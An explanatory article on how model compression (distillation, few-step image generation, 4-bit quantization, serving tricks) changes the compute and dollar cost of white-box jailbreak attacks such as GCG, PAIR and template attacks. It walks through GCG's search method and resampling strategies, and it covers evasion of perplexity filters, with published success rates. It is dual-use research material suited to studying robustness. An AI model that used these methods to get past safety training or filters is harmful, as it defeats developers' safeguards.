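# How distillation, quantization and few-step generation change the cost of white-box attacks on AI models

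## White-box attacks and the ways models are made cheaper

In a white-box attack on an AI model, the attacker has the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behavior, and can compute with them. The attacker is usually looking for an input, such as text that makes a language model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, or a starting point from which an image generator produces a picture its developer tried to prevent. With the weights, the attacker can search for this input instead of guessing, by repeatedly calculating how a small change to the input would shift the output and then making that change. Each round requires running the model, often many times.

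To make models cheaper to run, developers distill large models into small ones, store weights at lower precision, and retrain image generators to finish in a few steps instead of dozens. An attacker who downloads one of these models gets some of the same savings. The amount saved depends on how the attack searches and how the model was compressed.

### Access and safeguards

The taxonomy of machine learning attacks from the US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the training data, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Research on language models mostly uses a narrower meaning. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 studies, defines white-box access as having the model's parameters (also called weights), architecture and gradients. It defines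 black-box access as seeing only inputs and outputs, and gray-box access as something in between, such as seeing the probabilities of output words. The narrower meaning is more useful here because an attacker can compute gradients without the training data.

In practice, the kind of access people have to a model depends on how its developer releases it. Publishing the weights gives everybody white-box access. Hosting the model as an online service gives the public query access, and the host can log queries, limit them and ban users.

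An attacker may have to get past both safety training and a safety filter. After its initial training on huge amounts of text, a language model will produce harmful material, so the developer trains it further on good answers and on human preferences between answers. This safety training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. The developer may also add a safety filter, a separate classifier that checks prompts or outputs and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. NIST warns that attackers can target these classifiers too, and that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects. Image generators also have filters, and some developers use concept erasure, which edits the generator's weights so that it stops producing a chosen kind of content.

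Someone with the weights has more direct methods than searching for inputs. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists fine-tuning among the white-box attacks. It cites one team that badly weakened models' safety training with 100 harmful examples and under an hour on one graphics processor (GPU). An attacker running a private copy can also leave out the filter. Input search therefore matters most when someone else runs the system with its safeguards in place and the attacker has the same or similar weights.

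### Gradients and the search loop

A neural network is a chain of simple calculations arranged in layers. In a forward pass, the computer feeds an input through the layers in order and gets an output. For a language model, the output is a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The attacker also needs a loss, a single number $L(x)$ that scores the output for the input $x$ and falls as the output gets closer to what the attacker wants.

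The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number in the input. For a small change $d$,

$$L(x+d) \approx L(x) + \nabla L(x)\cdot d,$$

so the gradient predicts which small changes will lower the loss, and by how much. One could estimate the slopes by nudging each input number in turn and running the model again, but a modest photograph contains hundreds of thousands of numbers. A backward pass gets all the slopes at once. It starts from the loss and applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, back toward the input, using intermediate values that the computer kept from the forward pass. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, a study of the computing cost of attacks on language models, count a backward pass as about twice the work of a forward pass. Developers train models with the same machinery. They hold the examples fixed and adjust the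 weights, whereas the attacker holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input.

Gradient-based search is then a loop:

1. Run the current input forward and score the output.
2. Run backward to get the gradient.
3. Use the gradient to propose one or more changes to the input.
4. Keep the best result and go round again, until the attack works or the budget runs out.

Images suit this loop well because a pixel value can change slightly, say from 0.50 to 0.51, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly. According to NIST, two research groups did this independently in 2013. Later methods differ mainly in how they take their steps. The fast gradient sign method takes one step, while projected gradient descent takes many and, after each one, brings the image back within a set distance of the original so that a person would notice nothing odd. An image generator also has a continuous input,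 the random noise it starts from. The attacker can adjust that noise as freely as pixels, but must then compute the gradient back through every pass the generator made.

### Why text takes trial and error

An attacker changing text can only replace one token with another, from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and can't make a small change like moving a pixel value from 0.50 to 0.51. The gradient describes the effect of small changes, so estimates based on it can be badly wrong for a token replacement. For years this made automatic attacks on language models unreliable, and people who wanted to get past safety training mostly wrote their prompts by hand.

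In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) got around the problem by using the gradient only to shortlist candidate tokens. Their method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a string of tokens, called the suffix, to a harmful request. The loss is the negative log probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing to help. This assumes that a model that has begun to comply will usually continue.

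To make the gradient usable, GCG represents each suffix token as a row of zeros with a single one marking the token's place in the vocabulary. A backward pass gives a slope for every entry in every row, which roughly predicts how each possible replacement at each position would change the loss. GCG shortlists the replacements with the best predictions, draws a random sample of single-token swaps from the shortlist, and runs the model forward on each resulting suffix to find its true loss. It keeps the best one and repeats. Although GCG is a gradient attack, these forward passes are by far the largest part of its computation, and each one takes less computation on a smaller model.

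The success of an attack depends heavily on the search algorithm as well as the model. On Vicuna, an open chat model, GCG produced the exact target reply in 88 of 100 cases, compared with 25 for an older method called AutoPrompt and none for two other gradient methods. AutoPrompt is nearly the same algorithm as GCG. The main difference is that at each step AutoPrompt picks one position in advance and tries replacements only there, while GCG considers all positions. Any estimate of the resources needed to attack a model therefore applies only to a particular algorithm, and a better algorithm can lower it without any change to the model. Researchers have continued to develop GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists successors that change GCG's objective, its starting point or the placement of the added tokens, and itself builds on the same loop.

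### What each kind of saving saves

Distillation in its original sense cuts the number of parameters. The developer runs the same training data through a large teacher model and a smaller student, then adjusts the student to bring its output probabilities closer to the teacher's (*Beyond FLOPs*, 2026). Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced the technique in 2015 for image classifiers. Language model developers often use a looser version, in which they sample worked answers from a leading model and fine-tune a smaller open model on them, according to *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026). In both versions, a forward or backward pass through the student takes less compute than the same pass through the teacher.

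Unlike ordinary distillation, few-step distillation reduces the number of times a network runs to produce an image. A typical current image generator starts with random noise and runs the same network repeatedly, each time estimating the direction toward a clean picture and moving part of the way. Ziv and Sharif (2026), in *Haste Makes Waste?*, give the default as 28 steps for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 50 for FLUX Dev, two widely used open generators. The student usually has the teacher's architecture and starts from the teacher's weights. The developer then trains it to do in one to four large steps what the teacher does in dozens of small ones.

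The step count can understate how much computation a few-step model saves. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large runs its network twice at every step, once with the prompt and once without, and exaggerates the difference so that the picture follows the prompt more closely. A 28-step image therefore takes 56 runs. The few-step version, SD3.5 Turbo, has this guidance trained into its weights and needs four runs, a fourteenth as many. FLUX Dev also needs only one run per step, through a technique called guidance distillation, but it still takes 50 steps, so a model can have guidance distillation without few-step distillation.

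Developers have several ways to train a few-step model. In progressive distillation, which *Image Generation Models* (2026) traces to Salimans and Ho, the student learns to work in half as many steps as its teacher, then becomes the teacher for the next round. Other methods train the student to match the teacher's overall distribution of images, or train it against a second network that learns to detect its output.

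Few-step distillation does not require a small model. *Simplifying and Improving On-Policy Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion* (2026) distills generators of 12 and 20 billion parameters into four-pass versions, and *High-Fidelity Two-Step Image Generation via Teacher-Aligned End-to-End Distillation* (2026) reduces a 6-billion-parameter model to two passes. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein]* is a commercial example with 9 billion parameters, distilled to four steps. The company also offers an undistilled base version of the same size.

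Quantization saves memory by rounding each weight to a coarser scale, so that it can be stored in 4 bits instead of 16. According to the model card for *Kimi-K2-Instruct-quantized.w4a16*, a compressed copy of a trillion-parameter language model, this reduces GPU memory and disk space by about 75 percent. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 4, which can decide whether it fits on a home computer. Other people used to quantize a model after its release, but developers now sometimes release the weights already quantized. The weights of Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters, come in a 4-bit format. According to NVIDIA's page for the model, Moonshot trained it with that format in mind from the fine-tuning stage onward.

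Quantization doesn't change the number of parameters or the number of multiplications in a pass. An attacker may not benefit from the memory saving either. In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) needed gradients from a 4-bit language model, but its integer arithmetic could not supply them. They expanded the rounded weights back into a 16-bit format and searched on that copy, which behaves like the quantized model but takes up as much memory as the unquantized one.

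The last group of savings comes from the software that serves a language model. The model writes one token at a time, and each new token needs another forward pass. A key-value cache stores intermediate results for the text so far, so the computer doesn't have to recompute them. Speculative decoding adds a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead. The large model then checks all the guesses in a single forward pass, as *H-Spec* (2026) explains. The software accepts a guess with probability $\min(1, P_T/P_D)$, where $P_T$ and $P_D$ are the probabilities that the large model and the draft model gave that token. At the first rejection, the software draws a replacement from a corrected version of the large model's distribution.

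This rule leaves the output distribution unchanged, including refusals, and *DiFR* (2025) gives the usual speed-up as two to three times. Some newer variants relax the check to go faster, but *Revisiting Lossy Verification in Speculative Decoding* (2026) shows that this changes what the model writes, sometimes making it much worse.

Serving tricks do little to speed up a search like GCG. The request, the suffix and the target opening of the reply are all known before the model runs, so one forward pass scores the whole sequence and no tokens need to be drafted. Caching avoids recomputing the part of the prompt before the first changed token. Otherwise, the tricks speed up only the occasional check in which the attacker has the model write a full reply to see whether the attack has worked.

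### From a cheaper pass to more harm

Reducing the compute needed for each pass through a model does not necessarily reduce the compute needed for a successful attack. The total is the compute per round multiplied by the number of rounds, and compression may increase or decrease the number of rounds the search needs. Even if the attack does become cheaper, it does not necessarily cause more harm. Ehghaghi and colleagues borrow the idea of a work factor from older computer security, meaning the effort an adversary must spend to break a system, and point out that a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it costs less than the result is worth. A lower cost changes little if the attack was already affordable or if there is a cheaper way to get the same result.

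An attack's success rate is the share of harmful requests on which it works, so it depends on what researchers count as working. GCG's loss rewards only an agreeable opening. When Agnihotri and colleagues attacked their 4-bit model, many of the replies sounded compliant but only some contained anything harmful, so a check for refusal phrases counted far more successes than a judge that assessed the content. Hong and colleagues found that a low success rate can also make a model look safer than it is, because the model may have simply failed to carry out the disguised request. A small distilled model seems especially likely to be misjudged this way.

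Ehghaghi and colleagues compared GCG with an attack that inserts the request into ready-made templates, such as role-play scenarios. The templates needed less computation to reach a 50 percent success rate at every model size they tried. Real attackers also seem to use simple methods. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing-page detector had marked as uncertain. They found 100 that attackers had altered to fool the detector. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, and none of the 100 samples showed signs of optimization.

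## What an attack costs, by arithmetic

A gradient-based search repeats the same few calculations on the same network, so one can estimate how much computation it needs from the size of the model, the length of the input and the number of rounds. The estimates below are fairly good for the number of operations and much rougher for time and money, but they are good enough to show which savings from compression also benefit an attacker.

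### One step of a text search

In a forward pass through a language model, each weight takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token. For a model with $N$ parameters and an input of $L$ tokens, the pass therefore costs about

$$C_{\text{forward}} \approx 2NL$$

floating-point operations, or FLOPs. This leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is small for short inputs. A backward pass costs about twice as much.

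A GCG step takes one gradient and then a forward pass for each candidate. For 128 candidates, Ehghaghi and colleagues put the cost of the search step at

$$C_{\text{step}} \approx (128 + 3)\times 2NL.$$

The 3 stands for the backward pass, which is counted as two forward passes, plus another 50 percent of that for handling a gradient with an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Varying this number between 2 and 4 changed the total by only about 1 percent on large models and 5 percent on a model with half a billion parameters.

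For a model with 8 billion parameters and an input of 100 tokens, a typical length in their experiments, one forward pass takes $1.6\times10^{12}$ FLOPs. One search step takes about $2.1\times10^{14}$, so 500 steps take about $10^{17}$, of which the backward passes account for only 2 percent. Attacking a student with 1 billion parameters takes an eighth as many FLOPs, or $1.3\times10^{16}$ for the same 500 steps.

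### Minutes and dollars

NVIDIA's H100, a data-center GPU that many cloud companies rent out, can perform just under $10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision. Real programs fall short of this peak because the chip is idle while data loads. Well-tuned code reaches about 40 percent of the peak, and at that speed 500 steps take 4.4 minutes on the 8-billion-parameter model and 33 seconds on the student.

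An index of completed H100 rentals stood at $2.74 an hour in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). At $2.74, the search costs 20 cents on the larger model and 2.5 cents on the student. List prices vary much more, from $1.99 to $12.29 an hour for on-demand rentals in the October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025). At those prices, the search on the larger model would cost between 15 and 89 cents.

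Reports differ on whether GPU rental prices are rising or falling. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply, but EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that the H100 price rose in the last week of November. This estimate is too rough for changes of a few percent to matter.

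Utilization matters far more, and 40 percent is optimistic for research code. Ehghaghi and colleagues needed up to ten hours on one L40S, a less powerful data-center GPU, to run GCG on 200 requests for at most ten steps each. By the formula above, 2,000 steps on an 8-billion-parameter model take $4.2\times10^{17}$ FLOPs. The GPU therefore averaged about 12 trillion operations per second on the search, a few percent of its peak, or less if many runs stopped early. If the H100 ran at 4 percent utilization instead of 40, the 500 steps would take 44 minutes and cost about 2 dollars.

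The student's eightfold saving may also be smaller in running time, because a small model gives a large GPU less work per pass. More of the chip then sits idle unless the attacker runs many candidates together.

Even 2 dollars is unlikely to stop someone who wants one particular answer. Compression matters more to an attacker who needs many searches. At the optimistic rate, 10,000 searches would cost about 2,000 dollars on the larger model and 250 on the student.

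### The gradient of an image generator

An attacker who adjusts an image generator's starting noise needs a gradient through every run of the network. If the generator runs its network $R$ times per image, each gradient takes $R$ forward passes and $R$ backward passes, which together require as much computation as $3R$ forward passes.

For Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which runs 56 times per image, one gradient takes as much compute as 168 forward passes. For the four-step version, it takes as much as 12. Both totals use a factor of 3, which may be somewhat too high. In training, a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass because it calculates gradients for both the weights and the intermediate values. An attacker who leaves the weights alone can skip their gradients, which brings the total closer to $2R$. Either way, the original model needs 14 times as much compute per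 gradient as the four-step version.

Suppose the network has 8 billion parameters and processes a picture as 4,000 patches, which act as tokens. One forward pass then takes about $6.4\times10^{13}$ FLOPs. A gradient takes $1.1\times10^{16}$ FLOPs through the original generator's 56 runs of the network and $7.7\times10^{14}$ through the few-step version's four. On an H100 at 40 percent utilization, the first gradient takes 27 seconds and the second takes 2. A search of 100 rounds would take 45 minutes and cost about 2 dollars on the original generator, or 3 minutes and 15 cents on the few-step version. A single gradient on the original requires as much compute as 50 GCG steps on a language model of the same size.

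Memory can be a harder limit than compute. The computer has to store the intermediate values from every run until the backward pass uses them. If one run's values take up 10 gigabytes, four runs need 40 gigabytes and 56 runs need 560. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the model's weights take up some of it.

The usual way around this is recomputation. The computer saves only the unfinished image between runs, which is small, and repeats each forward pass when the backward calculation reaches it. Memory use drops to roughly what a single run needs, but each run needs one more forward pass, so the total rises from $3R$ to $4R$. For the 28-step generator, this means 224 passes. An attacker on the four-step version may have enough memory to avoid recomputation, and would then need only 12. Each round of the attack would then take about 19 times less computation on the few-step model, a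 larger saving than in ordinary use.

### Paying for failed searches

Not every search works, and the attacker pays for the failures too. Let $c$ be the cost of one step, $T$ the number of steps in an attempt, and $p$ the chance that an attempt succeeds. If the attacker keeps restarting from scratch, and the attempts are independent, the first success takes $1/p$ attempts on average. The expected cost of a success is

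$$E = \frac{cT}{p}.$$

Compression lowers $c$ and may change $T$ and $p$ in either direction. The overall saving is the product of three ratios:

$$\frac{E_{\text{old}}}{E_{\text{new}}} = \frac{c_{\text{old}}}{c_{\text{new}}}\times\frac{T_{\text{old}}}{T_{\text{new}}}\times\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}}.$$

Suppose an attempt on the 8-billion-parameter model costs 20 cents and works half the time, so a success costs 40 cents. On the student, an attempt of the same length costs 2.5 cents, and a success costs 5 cents if the attempts also work half the time. But the number of steps an attempt on the student needs, and how often it works, can't be calculated from the speedup. If attempts need 2,000 steps instead of 500 and work only a quarter of the time, each costs 10 cents and a success costs 40 cents, which wipes out the eightfold saving. If distillation has instead weakened the model's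 safety training, the success rate $p$ rises and the saving is more than eightfold.

The formula also needs care with published success rates, because they average over requests of very different difficulty. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models*, put 100 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, an open chat model from Meta, without any attack. With one reply per request, 12 percent of the requests got a harmful reply. With ten replies, 31 percent got at least one. If every request had had a 12 percent chance on each try, ten replies would have produced at least one harmful reply for 72 percent of them. The model evidently complies readily with some requests and refuses others almost every time. The same problem probably affects restarted searches. Dividing by the average success rate overestimates the cost of the easy requests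 and underestimates the cost of the hard ones, and for a request that never works the cost has no limit.

### Costs that compression leaves alone

An attack usually involves more than the compressed network. An image attack may also have to compute gradients through the decoder, which turns the generator's output into pixels, and through a safety filter. These cost the same as before. Amdahl's law, a standard rule in computing, gives the overall speedup when a fraction $f$ of the original cost becomes $s$ times faster:

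$$S = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}.$$

If the generator takes up 90 percent of an attack's computing time and becomes 14 times faster, the attack becomes only about 6 times faster. Even an infinitely fast generator would make it only 10 times faster. The decoder and filter then take up 61 percent of the remaining time, so a faster filter would help the attacker more than further speeding up the generator.

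Text attacks have a fixed compute requirement of this kind if the attacker uses a judge, a separate language model that decides whether a reply is harmful. The judge that Ehghaghi and colleagues used has 8 billion parameters and reads about 2,000 tokens per verdict, which takes $3.2\times10^{13}$ FLOPs. If the judge gives a verdict after every step, attacking the student instead of the 8-billion-parameter model reduces the compute per step by a factor of 4 rather than 8, and judging the student's replies takes more compute than the search. An attacker can avoid most of this compute by checking replies only occasionally or reading them personally. The published totals seem to leave the judge out, since some are smaller than the compute for a single verdict.

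The table shows how much of each saving reaches a gradient-based search, before any change in the number of rounds or the success rate.

| Change to the model or software | Saving in ordinary use | Saving in gradient-based search |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation into a smaller model | Compute and memory per pass | Nearly all of it |
| Few-step distillation | Fewer runs per image | All of it, plus less memory for intermediate values |
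| Guidance distillation | One run per step instead of two | All of it |
| 4-bit storage of weights | About 75 percent less memory for weights | None if the attacker expands the weights to 16 bits |
| Low-precision arithmetic | Faster forward passes on suitable chips | Forward passes only |
| Key-value cache | No recomputation of earlier text | Only for the unchanged start of the prompt |
| Speculative decoding | Text generation two to three times faster | None, except when checking full replies |

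Low-precision arithmetic could speed up a text attack such as GCG much more than an attack on an image generator's noise. Integer calculations do not supply a usable gradient, but an attacker could keep two copies of a model, taking gradients from the 16-bit copy and scoring candidates on the faster, low-precision one. Scoring candidates takes 98 percent of GCG's computation, so doubling the speed of scoring would, in theory, make a GCG step almost twice as fast. In the image attack, backward passes take two thirds of the computation, so doubling the speed of the forward passes would make it only 1.2 times faster. The two copies would also have to behave similarly enough for a gradient from one to be useful on the other.

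### Search steps or more replies

The arithmetic so far assumes that the attacker uses the whole compute budget on searching. But language models normally choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one try and an answer on the next. An attacker can therefore stop the search early and ask for many replies. Beyer and colleagues treated this as dividing a fixed compute budget between search steps and replies, and calculated how much each one takes on Llama 3.1 8B. Generating a 256-token reply takes $3.8\times10^{12}$ FLOPs, and processing the prompt takes a similar amount, once per prompt.

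| Attack | How it changes the prompt | FLOPs per step | Replies for the same compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another language model rewrites it | $9.7\times10^{13}$ | 26 |
| BEAST | Adds tokens that the model finds likely | $2.2\times10^{14}$ | 58 |
| GCG | Swaps tokens with the help of the gradient | $3.3\times10^{14}$ | 87 |
| REINFORCE-GCG | As GCG, but scores sampled replies with a judge | $1.4\times10^{15}$ | 368 |
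| AutoDAN | Mutates and recombines prompts | $1.6\times10^{15}$ | 421 |

The last column divides each step's cost by the cost of one reply. The ratios in the paper's main text are somewhat different, and the one for GCG is 92. The paper's GCG step costs only about one and a half times as much as the one in the worked example above, although it tries several times as many candidates, probably because the paper's figure includes the saving from caching the start of the prompt.

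In its standard form, GCG generates a single reply at the end of the search, and that reply takes less than 0.01 percent of the computation. Beyer and colleagues found that attacks needed the least computation to match the harmful output of the standard attacks when they generated 100 to 200 replies and took fewer search steps. In the best cases, this reduced the total computation by a factor of 100. With GCG, generating 150 replies takes less computation than two search steps.

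After a GCG search on Llama 3.1 8B, the attack succeeded on 32 percent of requests with one reply per request and on 65 percent with 50. More replies give an unreliable judge more chances to make a mistake, so two people graded 400 replies that the judge had marked as harmful. They agreed with the judge on only 54 to 59 percent of them. Correcting for this lowered the two success rates to 25 and 62 percent, so the gain from extra replies remained.

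An attacker may hardly need the gradient for a poorly protected model. On Llama 3.1 8B, sampling a thousand replies to each unmodified request, with no search, produced harmful output for 61 to 71 percent of requests, depending on how random the sampling was. This takes about as much compute as a dozen GCG steps. On a version of Llama 2 7B with stronger safety training, the same sampling worked for only 9 percent of requests, while a GCG search followed by 50 replies worked for 37 percent. Another defense, Circuit Breakers, held both methods to roughly 10 percent. The search is therefore worth the compute on some models that resist plain requests, but not on all of them.

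The experiments also suggest why sampling more replies is such an efficient use of compute. As a GCG search went on, refusals became rarer, but on most of the models the replies that complied were no more likely to be seriously harmful than before. Once a search has made refusals less common, getting a harmful reply by sampling again takes less compute than getting one by improving the prompt further.

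This changes which kinds of compression help an attacker. Distillation into a smaller model cuts the compute needed for each step and each reply by about the same factor, so the best way to divide the compute budget between them stays roughly the same. Software that speeds up text generation but not gradient computation can still help an attacker, mainly one who generates hundreds of replies. Beyer and colleagues note that memory, not arithmetic, limits the speed of generation, and that an attacker needs techniques such as batching and speculative decoding to turn the saving in FLOPs into a saving in time. Storing weights in 4 bits should also help, because the chip reads less data for each token.

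The comparisons between models give each model the same number of FLOPs per parameter, so that small models don't look worse just because they take less compute to run. Measured this way, GCG succeeds slightly less often on Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, than on Llama 3.1 8B when the attacker takes one reply (25 percent against 32), and slightly more often with 50 replies (73 percent against 65). This leaves out the saving that matters most here, which is that an attacker with a fixed sum of money could afford about eight times as many steps and replies on Gemma as on Llama.

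### FLOPs, time, memory and money

Ehghaghi and colleagues prefer FLOPs because the count does not depend on the GPU or the quality of the code, both of which can change the running time enormously. FLOPs also put gradient steps, replies and judge verdicts on a single scale. Multiplying FLOPs by a suitable factor gives energy, time or dollars, but the factor differs between parts of an attack. Scoring many candidates at once keeps a GPU busy, while generating a single reply leaves most of it idle, so two attacks with equal FLOPs can take very different times. FLOPs also don't show whether the model fits in memory. An attack that needs 560 gigabytes is impossible for someone with one home GPU, however few operations it takes, whereas someone who rents can pay for more hardware or accept the extra passes of recomputation.

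A FLOP count also depends on what researchers include. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (Boreiko, Panfilov et al., 2025) counts every model used to produce the attack, including judges and models that rewrite prompts. The paper uses this method to compare two filters that block unnaturally worded prompts. One filter looks up how often pairs of neighboring tokens occur in a trillion tokens of ordinary text. The other runs the language model itself to measure how surprising the prompt is. Both are set to let 99.9 percent of normal prompts through.

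The researchers then adapted a random-search attack to each filter and tried it on 50 requests to Llama 2 7B. The attack succeeded on 90 percent of requests with no filter and on 62 percent with either filter. But the language-model filter took more computation to attack, a median of $2.3\times10^{17}$ FLOPs compared with $5.2\times10^{16}$ for the lookup filter, because the attacker has to run the language model on each attempted change.

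Boreiko and colleagues argue that the second filter creates a false sense of security, since the attack works just as often and only takes longer to find. Ehghaghi and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of cost in general. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive for realistic attackers, even if they can't make them impossible. At the H100 speed and price used above, the attack costs about 10 cents against the lookup filter and 45 cents against the second filter. A difference of 35 cents is too small to deter a realistic attacker, so Boreiko and colleagues seem to be right in this case. Cost could still be a real defense if it were thousands of times higher.

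Ready-made prompts are a problem for all of these measures. An attacker who copies a working prompt from the internet uses almost no computation, and Boreiko and colleagues acknowledge that their method would count a lookup table of such prompts as a zero-FLOP attack. Two of the attacks they tested, including the random search, start from templates that people had already written, so the totals for those attacks leave out the work of finding the templates. They consider this a limited problem because developers are likely to patch known templates in newer models. That is less reassuring when the weights are public, because a prompt that works on copies people have already downloaded will keep working on them. Once someone has found such a prompt, most attackers can use it without running a search, so the computation needed for each search step doesn't matter to them.

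## Experiments on smaller language models

Only experiments can show how many steps an attack's search needs on a smaller model and how often it succeeds. The most direct test would attack a distilled language model and its own teacher with the same amount of computation, but no one appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from model families trained at several sizes and from surveys of small models that include a few distilled ones.

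### Success against compute

Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked ten open models with GCG, with ready-made templates, and with PAIR, in which a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. They put 200 harmful requests to each model, repeated everything with ten random seeds, and allowed at most ten steps per request. A judge model checked the reply after every step, and the attempt ended at the first success. The researchers then plotted the share of requests that had succeeded against the average computation used per request, which they call a risk-compute curve.

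To compare curves, they read off the computation at which half the requests have succeeded. If $R(\lambda)$ is the share that succeeds within $\lambda$ steps and $C(\lambda)$ is the average number of FLOPs spent per request by then, this is

$$C_{0.5} = \min_{\lambda}\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda)\ge 0.5\,\}.$$

If fewer than half succeed within ten steps, they record the cost as infinite.

Three sizes of Qwen2.5, an open model family from Alibaba, provide the best test of the effect of model size, because Alibaba trained them in much the same way. The table gives computation in TFLOPs (trillions of FLOPs).

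| Qwen2.5 model | GCG, compute to 50% success | The same, per billion parameters | Templates, compute to 50% success | GCG success in ten steps | Template success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.0 | 41 | 8.2 | 99% | 99% |
| 3B | 173.7 | 56 | 13.4 | 81% | 98% |
| 7B | 399.7 | 53 | 22.8 | 73% | 94% |

The computation GCG needs rises 20-fold as the model grows 15-fold, from about 0.49 billion to 7.6 billion parameters. Most of the rise occurs because each pass through the larger model takes 15 times as much computation. The remaining factor of about 1.3 reflects greater resistance, meaning that the search needs more steps, and it arises entirely between 0.5 and 3 billion parameters. A second set of 100 requests, some of them shared with the first, gave almost the same ratio, 19.8.

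These searches were also very short. By the step-cost formula, one GCG step on a 100-token input takes about 13 TFLOPs on the smallest model and 200 on the largest, so half the requests had succeeded after an average of one and a half to two steps. A full GCG search usually runs for hundreds of steps. Tulu 3, another open family, includes a base model with 8 billion parameters and no safety training. That model's GCG total was 59.3 TFLOPs, less than a third of one step, so most of the requests must have worked before any search began.

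The totals therefore depend heavily on how readily a model complies after very little search. They don't show whether the five-hundredth step helps as much on a small model as on a large one. The cost is also tiny, since at the H100 speed and price used earlier, 400 TFLOPs take about one second and cost a tenth of a cent.

### Templates and the judge's share of the bill

The template totals rose only 2.8-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects a model well against GCG but barely against templates. The GCG totals were certainly higher than the template totals, by a factor of 2.4 on the smallest model and 17.5 on the largest, but it is much less certain how their growth rates compare.

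A reply from the 7B model takes about 15 times as much computation as an equally long reply from the 0.5B model. If attacks on both models succeeded after the same number of attempts, the total computation should also have risen 15-fold. It rose by less, so some of the computation must be the same for both models, and the judge probably accounts for it.

It is unclear how much of the judge's compute the totals include. They are too small to include verdicts at the full 32 TFLOPs each. But ten replies from the smallest model take only about 3 TFLOPs, so its total of 8.2 TFLOPs must include something else. The totals probably include the judge's compute at a reduced figure. The appendix describes cutting the request and reply to 2,500 characters before judging, which would explain only part of the reduction.

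Counting about 5 TFLOPs per verdict would fit the totals for both the smallest Qwen2.5 model and the Tulu 3 base model. If so, the 0.5B model took about 1.5 template attempts to break and the 7B model about 2.5, and the computation spent on the target was roughly 25 times greater for the larger model. Most of the apparent difference between GCG and templates would then come from including the verdicts in the totals. An attacker who reads the replies personally would save about as large a fraction of the computation by targeting a small model with templates as with GCG. Subtracting the same amount per verdict from the GCG totals raises the resistance factor from 1.3 to nearly 2, so that factor is also rough.

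The judge's verdicts are another weak point. In one example in the appendix, PAIR starts from a request about downloading pirated files. After nine rewrites, the request is about sharing open-source software, and the model gives a harmless answer. The judge marks the answer unsafe, so the attack counts as a success. Results were similar across the ten seeds, which rules out chance variation but not a mistake the judge makes every time.

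*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) objects to measuring calls to the target and calls to the attacker's own helper model on one FLOP scale, because they are different resources and the target's host can limit calls to the target. This distinction matters less for someone running downloaded weights.

They also found that the ranking of two attacks can reverse with more calls, which is a bigger problem for a ten-step experiment. On Llama 3.1 8B, an attack called TAP, which uses a language model to explore many rewrites of a request, beat random changes to the prompt by 60.5 to 43.5 percent after five calls. After 100 calls, the random changes led by 96.0 to 91.5 percent. GCG could easily look worse in a ten-step test than in a long one, because it starts from a meaningless suffix and improves it one token at a time.

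### Models of equal size

Comparing models of the same size almost entirely removes the effect of size on how much computation an attack needs. Ehghaghi and colleagues attacked four versions of Tulu 3: the base model and the models its developers released after each of three further training stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first teaches the model to imitate good answers. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then trains it on pairs of better and worse answers, and a final round of reinforcement learning (RLVR) rewards answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems. They also compared Qwen3-4B with SafeRL, a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning.

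| Model | GCG, TFLOPs to 50% success | Templates, TFLOPs to 50% success | GCG success in ten steps | Template success in ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B, base | 59.3 | 9.2 | 100% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after SFT | Not reached | 52.4 | 31% | 50% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after DPO | 521.2 | 40.9 | 52% | 67% |
| Tulu 3 8B, after RLVR | 503.6 | 25.7 | 54% | 90% |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached | 21.2 | 36% | 86% |
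| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 | 24.5 | 67% | 83% |

After SFT, attacks with the templates took almost six times the resources, but the two later stages, DPO and RLVR, reversed half of that increase. The researchers suggest this happened because DPO's preference data contained few attacks and RLVR's rewards did not encourage refusals. The changes between stages are larger than the gain in resistance from making the Qwen2.5 models 15 times as large.

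The Qwen3-4B result is also evidence against any simple rule relating a model's size to its vulnerability. In this test, GCG succeeded on 36 percent of requests to Qwen3-4B and 73 percent of requests to the larger but older Qwen2.5 7B.

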